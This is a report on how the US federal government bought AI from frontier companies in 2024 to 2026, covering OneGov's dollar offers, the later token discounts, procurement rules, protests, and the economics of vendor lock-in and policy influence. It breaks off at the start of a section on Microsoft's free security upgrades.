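# Frontier AI Companies in US Government Operations, 2024 to 2026: Dependence and Influence over Policy

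## How the US government buys AI, and what dependence and influence mean

The United States federal government is the world's largest single customer. It spent more than $92 billion on information technology in 2021, according to Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*. Between 2024 and 2026, it began spending some of its technology money with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's company SpaceX since February 2026.

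Now that frontier AI companies supply the US government, one question is whether the government depends on any of them, meaning that replacing one would be slow and costly. Another is whether any company has gained a policy advantage from being a supplier. The answers can differ, but much of the public argument treats the two questions as one.

### The buyers

For civilian agencies the central buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals that other agencies can then use. Its OneGov programme bargains with software companies on behalf of the whole government as one customer, and in August 2025 it began to produce AI offers at a dollar or less per agency. In late November 2026 GSA's *Buy SI* page listed AI products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the AI search company Perplexity. (The "SI" follows from a September 2026 order by President Trump telling agencies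 to write "super intelligence" for AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported, and some official pages now use it.)

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys its own AI. It runs an unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, and separately arranges for models to run on its classified networks. The intelligence agencies also buy their own AI and publish far less about their purchases.

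Frontier AI companies often sell to these buyers through other companies. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that models run on. Google also develops its own models. Integrators, of which Palantir is the best known, build another company's model into the system that officials use.

### Routes to a sale

By default, the government buys AI under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, writes down what the agency needs, invites bids and picks the one that offers the best value. The guiding principle is "full and open competition". Eyre points out a weakness in the rules, which provide for competition for a contract but assume that a competitive market already exists. Three companies dominate cloud computing. However, contracting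 officers have wide discretion over contract terms, so an agency can usually ask for terms that would let it leave a supplier.

GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a shortcut within those rules. GSA agrees prices and terms with a seller in advance, so an agency can place an order without negotiating everything itself. Agencies get the OneGov discounts on Claude through the schedule. GSA directs agencies to a reseller for most of the AI products on its list. The reseller holds the schedule contract and takes the order.

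Other transaction agreements fall outside the standard procurement rules. Congress lets the Defense Department use them, chiefly for research and prototypes, to attract companies that would not accept ordinary contracting. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, it can award a production contract without holding another. This process is fast, but because the parties negotiate the terms, the clauses on data, permitted uses and what happens when the contract ends depend on how well each side bargained.

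An agency can also buy a model from its cloud provider. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026), agencies building their own tools can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI. These agencies may find it fairly easy to switch models within the same cloud but much harder to leave the cloud.

The model is least visible to the government when it is bought through an integrator. Claude was in use on classified military networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An official using such a toolkit may never deal with the model's developer, yet still lose part of the tool if the developer's model is no longer available.

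### Security approvals

An agency needs security approvals as well as a signed contract before it can use a product. Cloud services for civilian agencies need authorisation under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets common security requirements so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Its Low, Moderate and High levels reflect how much harm a breach would do. GSA accepts sellers that hold an authorisation or are in the process of getting one. An agency official must then sign an authorisation to operate before the system goes live.

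Each approval covers a particular product, so one company can have products at different stages. In October 2026 Anthropic's government product held FedRAMP High, while its ordinary business product, Claude Enterprise, was still in process for Moderate through a newer track, FedRAMP 20x.

The Defense Department uses a different scale, the Impact Levels. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* describes them as the Defense Information Systems Agency's security classes for cloud systems. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and some Claude models are approved for both on Amazon's government cloud. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a "semi-official term", refers to the most highly classified systems.

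Dozens of companies sell language models, but only the few that hold these approvals for a given network can replace one another there.

### What the rules ask of agencies

On 3 April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued two memoranda that set the rules for how civilian agencies use AI (M-25-21) and buy it (M-25-22).

M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), mostly promotes AI adoption. It gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and the larger agencies 180 days to write a public strategy for removing barriers to AI. It also defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as access to benefits or housing. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI and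 stop using it if they cannot control the risks. The memorandum advises that agencies "should consider" contract terms that prevent lock-in, in which switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave, but it does not require those terms.

M-25-22 goes into much more detail. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warned of "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" and set out steps for each stage of a purchase:

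- During market research, agencies should use product demonstrations to spot obstacles to leaving later.
- In the invitation to bid, they should generally state an interest in proposals that reduce lock-in, for instance through portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices.
- In the contract itself they must, where applicable, include terms against lock-in. These can include a duty on the seller to pass on knowledge, and rights for the agency to code and models produced under the contract.
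- Once they decide not to extend a contract, they should settle with the seller how they will get their data out and in what format.

Most of these provisions are recommendations, and the requirement at the contract stage lets the agency choose which protections it wants. A footnote on pricing is weaker still, because agencies need not apply it. It lists practices they can favour when comparing bids, such as offers without bulk pricing, minimum spending or exclusive discounts that steer all of a customer's money to one seller. However, contracts must permanently bar the seller from training its commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

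The memorandum also has gaps in coverage. It applies only to contracts from bidding rounds that opened on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after it was issued, and to renewals and extensions after that date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their first nominal-price offers in August 2025, before that date. The memorandum excludes common commercial products with some AI inside them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It also excludes the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system, where a failed supplier could do the most damage.

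The nearest equivalent for those buyers is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. In it, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt models from several companies. The agencies must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that personnel depend on.

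Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including those that are only subcontractors. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year if the relationship is necessary for national security. The agency head must report the waiver to two senior White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. A waiver would be unusually direct evidence of dependence, because the agency head would be stating in writing that the government could not yet do without the company.

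### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- March and September 2024: the Biden administration's budget office issues M-24-10, on using AI, and M-24-18, on buying it.
- January 2025: President Trump creates the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, and a day later OpenAI and its partners announce the Stargate data-centre venture at the White House.
- 3 April 2025: M-25-21 and M-25-22 replace the two Biden memoranda.
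- July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).
- August 2025: OpenAI (on the 6th), Anthropic (12th) and Google (21st) make nominal-price offers through OneGov, by the dates in Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026).
- February 2026: after a dispute over permitted uses, the government names Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds.
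- 1 May 2026: the Defense Department announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.
- June 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11.
- August and September 2026: a California judge finds one designation of Anthropic illegal, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported; on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel one by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.
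- September and October 2026: OpenAI and then Anthropic move their OneGov offers to discounts on token-based pricing, which charges by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, and Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, covered the two changes.

### Measuring dependence

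Dependence means how much work the government would lose, and for how long, if it had to replace a supplier. It is specific to each task and network. An agency may be able to drop a company's letter-drafting chatbot within a week but need months to replace the same company's model in a fraud-detection system.

Approved substitutes are easy to count, but the count can make the government look less dependent than it is. The May 2026 announcement named eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the group was a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. An infrastructure company that hosts models does not replace a company that develops them. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still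 finalising details, and the announcements gave no date for the models' availability. The number of working substitutes for any one classified task in May 2026 was therefore probably well below eight.

Time to replace is the time from an agency's decision to leave a supplier until the new system does the old one's job. It includes purchasing, security approval, technical rebuilding and testing. An agency that already runs two suppliers' models side by side avoids most of that time.

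The last measure is the work lost while waiting for a replacement. In one invented case, 1,000 clerks each save two hours a week with a chatbot, and a replacement takes four weeks to arrive, so the agency loses 8,000 hours. In another, 50 analysts spend half of a 40-hour week using a model built into a classified system and have no other way to do that work. Replacing the model takes 26 weeks, so the agency loses 26,000 hours even though it has a twentieth as many users.

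Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to dependence, though companies and agencies mostly publish those. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that over 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months. Anthropic counted about 500 federal, state and local organisations using Claude in October 2026, and said use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. These figures matter a little, because people can't depend on a tool they never use, but they don't show how many users could switch to another model the next day.

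### What would count as influence over policy

Influence over policy means a government decision that would have been different if the supplier had been easy to replace, or had not been a supplier at all. Officials might soften a rule because they cannot do without a company's model, which is influence through dependence. They might also soften it because the company's staff are in the building every week and explain its view well. That influence comes from being a supplier, and it could operate even if five substitutes were ready.

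Showing either dependence or influence requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A company getting the policy it wanted proves little by itself, because the government may have wanted the same thing anyway. M-25-21 told agencies to speed up their use of AI in April 2025, four months before the first nominal-price offers, so any dependence those offers later created cannot explain it. A company may also have influenced policy through lobbying and political donations, which are open to companies that sell the government nothing. Or officials who already favoured the company may have given it both the contract and the policy.

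Contracts also give the buyer power over the seller. Eyre writes that President Roosevelt used defence contracts in 1941 to forbid racial discrimination by contractors, and that later presidents attached conditions on wages, union notices and sick leave. In a dispute, a supplier with a lot of federal revenue to lose may give way before the government does.

Better evidence that dependence gives a supplier influence would be a record of officials justifying a decision by saying the supplier would be hard to replace, or a policy that shifted in the supplier's favour only after dependence had built up. It would also help if a supplier won a concession that a similar company without federal contracts sought but failed to get. Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's list, which shows that being a supplier did not protect it from exclusion, but not that it had no effect on any other decision.

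## Nominal-price offers to civilian agencies

Under the nominal-price offers, one payment of a dollar or less normally covered every employee in an agency for about a year. By late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to token-based pricing, while Google, xAI and Perplexity still charged each agency less than 50 cents.

The table draws mainly on two GSA lists. *OneGov IT* shows the offers before the first ones ended, and the *Buy SI* price list shows them as of 25 November 2026. GSA had not changed the price list further by 1 December.

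| Supplier | Product | Price | Start | End | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | August 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token prices until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | August 2025 | 31 October 2026, after an extension | 40% off token prices until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | None announced |
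| xAI | Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 | 14 March 2027 | None announced |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | Before September 2026 | 31 March 2027 | None announced |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Free for up to 12 months | September 2025 | Agencies had to opt in by September 2026 | Multi-year discount on Copilot and Microsoft 365 together |
| Meta | Llama models | Free to download | 2025 | No promotional period | None needed |

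An agency could take all five of the priced offers for a total of $3.14, which made it cheap to keep a second supplier.

Microsoft gave Copilot free only to agencies that were already paying for G5, its top government office package, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* (2025). Meta lets anyone download Llama for free, but an agency has to find and pay for the computers to run it. GSA's November price list includes neither product.

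### Anthropic's dollar: per agency or per user

Sources differ on the price of Anthropic's offer. GSA (2025) announced the deal as "Access for $1 Per Agency". A year later, GSA's OneGov list gave the price as "$1 per User", as did Will (2026) in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* gives the price as $1 per agency with unlimited seats, but its *Public Sector FAQs* describes a "$1/month" offer.

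The original price was almost certainly per agency. Carahsoft, the reseller that held the GSA contract, sold Claude at a "price per organization" in a purchase guide that ran to 30 September 2026. GSA's "per User" entry had the same end date, so the two describe the same offer, and GSA's entry looks like a mistake. The price for the extra month of October 2026 is less certain, because public reports of it are based on GSA's list. An agency with 10,000 employees would pay $1 at a per-agency price and $10,000 at a per-user price, and even the higher figure is very little for software on that scale.

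### What the price covered

All the priced offers gave agencies ordinary chat. OpenAI set no limit on the number of users, and Carahsoft promised not to "true up" its customers, meaning count users later and bill for the extra ones. Google's standard set-up covered 1,000 users, and Carahsoft added more at no charge during the promotion. Google's bundle was also unusually broad. According to GSA, it included enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and a way for employees to build their own AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

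Heavy use and the strongest models mostly cost extra. GSA (2025) announced 60 days of unlimited access to OpenAI's advanced models, after which agencies had to buy packs of credits. GSA had advertised access to Anthropic's "frontier models", but under the terms in Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, Anthropic's $1 offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet, its small and mid-sized models. Agencies that wanted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, paid extra for seats and paid a cloud provider for usage.

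xAI reserved its higher usage limits for paid subscriptions. Those were also the subscriptions it had aligned with FedRAMP and the military Impact Levels, as GSA described them. An agency with sensitive data might therefore have needed the upgrade before it could use Grok for much of its work.

The companies also differed in how much help they included. xAI committed engineers to work with agencies, and Anthropic promised technical support. OpenAI included introductory training but charged for a dedicated manager and round-the-clock support. Its customers could also buy between five weeks and a year of help from the consulting firms Slalom and BCG. Carahsoft advertised "seamless integration with agency workflows" as a benefit of the basic ChatGPT product, but staff to help with that integration came with the paid packages.

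None of the published terms for the one-dollar and 47-cent offers fixed a later price. Google's customers "must renew at a per user price", according to Carahsoft's guide, which didn't give the price. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, which protected agencies from a surprise bill but gave them no right to keep the service. The guide's prices based on the number of users applied to the optional extras, though some press coverage took them as a hint about renewal. For Claude, both the offer and the access expired. An earlier version of the terms, in Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, had set the expiry date at 10 August 2026.

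OpenAI's offer had the same end date for every agency, so one that ordered ChatGPT in June 2026 got less than four months at the nominal price. By that summer, the offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to end on 30 September, the last day of the federal budget year, so agencies using more than one of them faced multiple renewals at once.

### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells its own generative AI products to government, tried to stop the offers soon after they began. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears complaints about federal contracts. A week later its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, confirmed that it had also protested the Google deal, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*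 (2025).

The complaint was partly about price. Chaillan argued that procurement rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. He accepted that GSA could negotiate volume discounts but told Washington Technology that he didn't know how these deals had passed legal review (*Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). Ask Sage also argued that an unlimited licence for a dollar would lock agencies in, which would weaken competition for later contracts.

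Ask Sage also objected on security grounds, saying that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal authorisation and that Claude did not meet export-control requirements. The concern about authorisation had some basis, since Anthropic said that Claude Enterprise, one of the two products in its $1 deal, had no US government authorisation. However, GSA also accepts products that are still going through the FedRAMP process.

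GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 18 December 2025 without ruling on the merits. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), it based the dismissal on how GSA had made the deals. GSA had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's existing schedule contract in June 2024, and in August 2025 it only changed the price list. GAO reviews contract awards, but it generally treats a change to an existing contract as administration, which is outside its powers.

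Ask Sage tried to use an exception for changes so large that they go beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder can bring such a claim. GAO classed Ask Sage as a supplier, not a bidder, because it sold its products through Carahsoft, on the same schedule contract as OpenAI. GAO used nearly identical reasoning for Claude, which GSA had added to the contract in July 2025, a month before the price fell to a dollar.

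Chaillan blamed "exploitative loopholes" and predicted that the deals would waste billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The two rulings did not cover the Google protest, but Google's offer stayed in force and GSA later extended it.

The outcome left a gap in oversight, because a company that sells through the same reseller as its rivals can't challenge a rival's price at GAO, however low it is. GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in, and says the agreements came from "competitive, FAR-based processes". Agencies must still follow the schedule's normal ordering rules, including obtaining quotes, and GSA made similar deals with several rival companies. But the $1 prices for ChatGPT and Claude came from amendments to one reseller's contract, without the AI companies bidding against each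 other.

### Access and use

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov AI products, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* attributes these figures to Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products. In September GSA put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

This total counts everyone whose agency had placed an order, including employees who never opened the product. It probably also includes military personnel or counts people twice where their agency took two products, since the federal government has only a little over two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. The number of orders is also hard to interpret, because one order can cover a small office or a whole department.

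OpenAI has described its own figure in several ways. A spokesperson told FedScoop in August 2026 that the company had over a million users across federal, state and local government. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), which OpenAI published a month later, states that more than a million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT. OpenAI's page for government customers states that over a million public-sector professionals "rely on" its products. Of these descriptions, only the last would suggest dependence. The million also includes an unstated number of state and local employees.

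The number of people using Claude for Government each week rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The company gave no starting number, so the increase could have been from 500 users to 4,000 or from 50,000 to 400,000. FedScoop had asked Anthropic how many people used Claude through OneGov and got no reply. Google answered FedScoop's questions with links to examples of Gemini in government.

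The companies' examples suggest that some offices use the tools for substantial work. OpenAI reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used its products for literature reviews that had previously taken days or months, and produced most of the initial reports in under 30 minutes. Of the experts who took part, 92% reported productivity gains. Such examples may not be typical, because a company has no reason to publicise agencies that ordered the product but barely used it. Without the tool or a substitute, the CDC's reviews would presumably slow down again, but Claude or Gemini might do the same job.

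### What the $1.4 billion of savings measures

GSA says that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion by September 2026, including about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. It did not say what it was comparing the nominal prices with. GSA says it generally judges OneGov prices using past spending, market research, historical prices and talks with agencies and industry, so several baselines are possible.

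GSA's figure of $1.4 billion works out to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* put the usual price of ChatGPT Enterprise at around $60 per user per month, or $720 a year. At that price, a year's licences for everyone with access would have cost about $2.5 billion, and $1.4 billion would have bought about 1.9 million, or more at a discount. GSA may well have multiplied some commercial price by a number of licences, but these calculations don't confirm it.

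If it did, the figure overstates what agencies gained. Few agencies would have bought a licence for every employee at $720 a year, and an agency doesn't save $720 on a licence that nobody uses. A stricter baseline would be what agencies would have spent on AI without the offers, which is unknown but probably much smaller. The saving might be close to nothing compared with what they had been spending on chatbots before August 2025.

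GSA's early projections were even larger. It said the Microsoft agreement alone, which covered cloud and office software as well as Copilot, could save about $3.1 billion in its first year. A year later, GSA's savings total for all of OneGov was little more than half that.

Anthropic's new terms came with a savings estimate of $1 billion. If that estimate assumes a 40% discount from list prices, it implies that government customers who had been paying $1 would pay Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion for usage worth $2.5 billion at list price.

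### From a nominal price to a discount

Officials had expected prices to rise. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not think renewal would cost $1. He hoped the companies would use the promotional year to work out what each agency's usage cost them, then propose a price based on that cost. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, warned that agencies would have lost their bargaining power by the time they renewed.

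OpenAI was the first to agree new terms, which Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* on 10 September 2026, less than three weeks before the old agreement expired. Since 1 October agencies have paid half the normal price for the tokens they use. OpenAI waives its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and requires no minimum spending. The agreement runs for 27 months and also covers state, local and tribal governments, which raises the number of eligible employees to about 23 million. According to OpenAI, each agency places and funds its own order. OpenAI limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage".

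Anthropic took longer. Within the preceding year, GSA had removed Claude from its schedule while the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic first extended the dollar price by a month, to 31 October. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount, also with no minimum, on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and models that agencies' own software uses directly. Agencies buying from Anthropic got the discount immediately, while those buying through a cloud provider would get it "in the coming months".

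Google has kept its nominal price, extending the offer from 30 September to 15 November, as Wilkinson reported, and then to 28 February 2027. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA posted the second extension on 17 November, two days after the offer had formally expired. Until then, an agency planning its budget could not tell from GSA's list whether Gemini would cost it 47 cents or a price per user.

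Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's buying arm, called paying for use "the next logical step". She said that GSA had launched the offers so that agencies could try new technology before going through a long purchasing process. GSA also now charges agencies for USAi, its platform for testing rival models, which was free to them at launch.

The new terms are in some ways better for agencies than the renewal Google's customers had been told to expect. An agency pays nothing for employees who don't use the product, and it can stop at any time without wasting a prepaid licence. Although GSA refers to "stable, discounted pricing", the published terms fix the percentage discount, not the price per token. An agency's bill therefore rises in proportion if a company raises its list price or a new model uses more tokens for the same task.

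Bills will also be harder to predict. Wilkinson reported that the analyst firm Gartner has criticised AI companies for giving too little information about how they calculate token use. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that "a small group of power users" can account for much of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

### One agency's bill

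The OneGov lists give percentage discounts but no price per token, a short piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. This example therefore uses Anthropic's 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Newer models have different prices, but Sonnet is used here because the $1 offer covered it.

A hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees might have 3,000 who use Claude for chat on each of 230 working days a year. Each has ten exchanges a day, with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per exchange. That makes 6.9 million exchanges a year, or 13.8 billion input tokens and 3.45 billion output tokens. At list price, the input would cost $41,400 and the output $51,750, for a total of $93,150. The 40% discount reduces the total to $55,890.

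The agency also has 100 programmers who use Claude Code. A coding agent rereads large parts of a project as it works, so this estimate assumes that each programmer's agent reads 5 million tokens a day and writes 100,000. Over the year, the agents would read 115 billion tokens and write 2.3 billion, which would cost $379,500 at list price and $227,700 after the discount.

| Use | Annual bill under the dollar offer | Annual bill with 40% off tokens |
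|---|---|---|
| Chat, 3,000 employees | $1 | $55,890 |
| Coding, 100 programmers | $379,500 | $227,700 |
| Total | $379,501 | $283,590 |

The example leaves out seat fees and the lower rates that companies often charge for text a model has already processed. It also assumes that the discount applies to all the coding work, which was not yet true in October 2026 for agencies buying through a cloud provider.

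This agency's total bill falls because the $1 offer never covered its most expensive work. For an agency that only used chat, the bill would rise from $1 to nearly $56,000 a year, but that is less than $19 per user. Heavier use of agents is the larger budget risk. If all 3,000 chat users began to use agents as heavily as the programmers do, their bill would reach about $6.8 million a year, even with the discount.

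How much the same agency saved depends heavily on the baseline. The dollar offer saved it $7.2 million on chat compared with 10,000 licences at $60 a month, but about $93,000 compared with the list price of the tokens its staff used.

Bills of this size would not force most agencies to leave a supplier. Gemini will remain available for 47 cents until the end of February 2027, so an agency that pays for ChatGPT or Claude before then is turning down a nearly free alternative. It may think the paid product is better, or it may find switching too much trouble, and only the second reason would be lock-in. Figures on orders and spending since October could show how many agencies stayed, but not which reason they had for staying.

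## How switching costs form and what rules try to lower them

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why customers stay with a supplier when a rival charges less. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Paul Klemperer identified three kinds of switching costs. The first is transaction costs, which for an agency include making a new purchase, getting a new security approval and transferring files. The second is learning costs, because staff must learn the new product and some of their knowledge of the old one becomes useless. The third is costs that sellers create by contract, for example with a discount that the customer forfeits by leaving.

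An incumbent supplier can charge up to a rival's price plus the customer's switching cost, because the customer saves nothing by leaving until the price exceeds that total. Sellers can foresee this before the first sale, so they discount early to win uncommitted customers and expect to recover the discount later. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer called this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs" in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007).

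Early discounts can be large enough to offset the higher prices that follow. If sellers compete hard at the start, they give away all the profit they expect to make later, and the customer pays no more overall than in a market without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer thought this was possible, but that switching costs more often weaken competition and strengthen the incumbent. In government, the officials who accept a free year can also announce a saving immediately, while the later bill may come out of someone else's budget.

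### An invented example

Suppose an agency has 10,000 users (all figures here are invented). The service costs $300 per user per year to provide, and a rival charges the same amount. Switching would cost the agency $400 per user. The incumbent won the agency's business by giving away the first year. The second column shows the same agency if its staff already use a rival's product too, which cuts the switching cost to $100 per user.

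| | Staff use one product | Staff already use a rival too |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost per user | $400 | $100 |
| Seller's cost for the free year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Most it can later collect above the rival's price | $4 million | $1 million |
| Seller's overall result | $1 million gain | $2 million loss |

The seller can collect the $400 only once. It could charge $700 per user for one year, or $400 a year for four years, but an agency that expected to pay more than $400 extra in total would do better to leave. Some agencies will also stop using AI altogether when the free year ends. If a quarter did, the seller's average later gain would fall to $3 million and it would only break even.

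The example probably overstates what a free year costs an AI company. In the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's 2025 prices, an agency of the same size used $93,150 of chat a year at list price, or about $9 per employee. A company that gave that away could recover it from even a small switching cost, and at $100 per user it would recover it more than ten times over. A second supplier therefore limits how much an agency can lose, but it doesn't necessarily make a free year a bad investment for the seller.

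An incumbent can also use its advantage to get something other than a higher price. The agency in the first column would put up with slow support, weak data terms or restrictions on use, as long as the harm to it came to less than the $4 million it would spend on leaving. Dependence would give a company influence over policy in the same way.

### Tillipman's case against the dollar deals

Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University applied this reasoning to OneGov in a March 2026 research paper. Tillipman wrote that the promotional prices make the change sound low-risk, but "the true economics" appear later, in running costs, dependence on the product and weaker bargaining power.

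The paper draws on section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers buying-in. A company buys in when it bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, either by raising the contract price through changes or by winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The regulation does not ban low bids, but it tells contracting officers to keep the seller from recovering its losses in those ways and to get a price commitment covering as much of the programme as practical.

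Neither protection gave much help to agencies that took the nominal-price offers. The limit on follow-on contracts applies where officials analyse the seller's costs, which they seldom do for commercial software because they can compare market prices instead. The published terms of the one-dollar and 47-cent offers did not commit the sellers to any later price. Tillipman wants binding prices for the period after a promotion, public disclosure of renewal terms, and a record of how much each agency has come to depend on the product.

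Tillipman conceded that the deals might not create traditional technical lock-in to one product, but was concerned about behavioural lock-in, in which people stay with a product because switching is a nuisance. FedScoop reported that Tillipman told a George Mason University webinar "I would weep" about being made to delete a Claude account full of saved work.

Staff who are used to a product and like it may also keep using it through personal accounts after their agency drops it, which leaves the agency with less control over its data than before. In a Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

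### What agencies got at renewal

In the March paper, Tillipman predicted that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." The autumn 2026 renewals partly test that prediction. They were worse for agencies than the dollar offers because OpenAI and Anthropic began to charge for every token, but agencies still got discounts of 40% to 50% off commercial list prices for more than two years. OpenAI's agreement also incorporates GSA's AI terms for safeguarding government data.

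Under the economic theory, Claude's price should be compared with its rival's, and Google was still charging 47 cents per agency. In the earlier illustration, chat on Claude cost an agency with 10,000 employees $55,890 a year after the discount. Gemini would have cost that agency almost nothing, so the premium for staying with Claude was small, at nearly $6 per employee. Companies that believed agencies faced switching costs of several hundred dollars per user, and that were free to exploit them, could have tried to charge much more.

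GSA has an explanation for why they didn't. Stanton argued in August that agencies that negotiate separately lose leverage and end up with higher prices and different terms. In the renewals, GSA negotiated one discount for all agencies, so a company could not charge more to the agencies that depended on it most. The companies may also have accepted low margins to keep government customers until 2028, when the discounts end and they can negotiate again. The renewals so far count against the stronger form of Tillipman's prediction, but one round of bargaining, with one large supplier still almost free, is a weak test.

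The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, warned that once the OneGov discounts ended, agencies might keep their deployments small or abandon useful tools because nobody had budgeted for the full cost. Washington Technology covered the group's paper in *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations*. An agency that can stop using a product isn't locked in, though it may lose something of value.

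The discounts may still make leaving harder over time. Will reported that OpenAI's agreement includes half-price access to some of Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity platform. An agency that adopted both products would have to replace both if it left OpenAI.

### Whether rivals keep switching cheap

The main reply to Tillipman is that agencies had several AI suppliers to choose from, all at similar prices. Chatbots are also much more alike than payroll systems are, so someone who can get a useful summary from ChatGPT needs little training to get one from Gemini. If the incumbent raises its price, the agency can tell staff to use a different chatbot.

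This reply holds best for casual chat. It is weaker when an agency has built tools on one company's model, because developers must adapt and retest those tools for the next one. A licence for a second product also does little to lower switching costs unless staff use it. In the invented example, the switching cost fell to $100 because staff already worked with both products, but working with both takes time that a busy office may not want to spend.

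Competition also doesn't help much if all the suppliers raise prices together. An incumbent can charge up to its rival's price plus the switching cost, so when the rival raises its price, the incumbent can too. OpenAI and Anthropic moved to paid use a month apart. If Google also ends its nominal price in February 2027, as it currently plans to, agencies will still have competing suppliers, but none will be nearly free.

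### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft had similarly used free products to expand its federal business, Renee Dudley of the news organisation ProPublica reported in November 2024. In the summer of 2021, after a series of serious hacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the country's cybersecurity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to the government.

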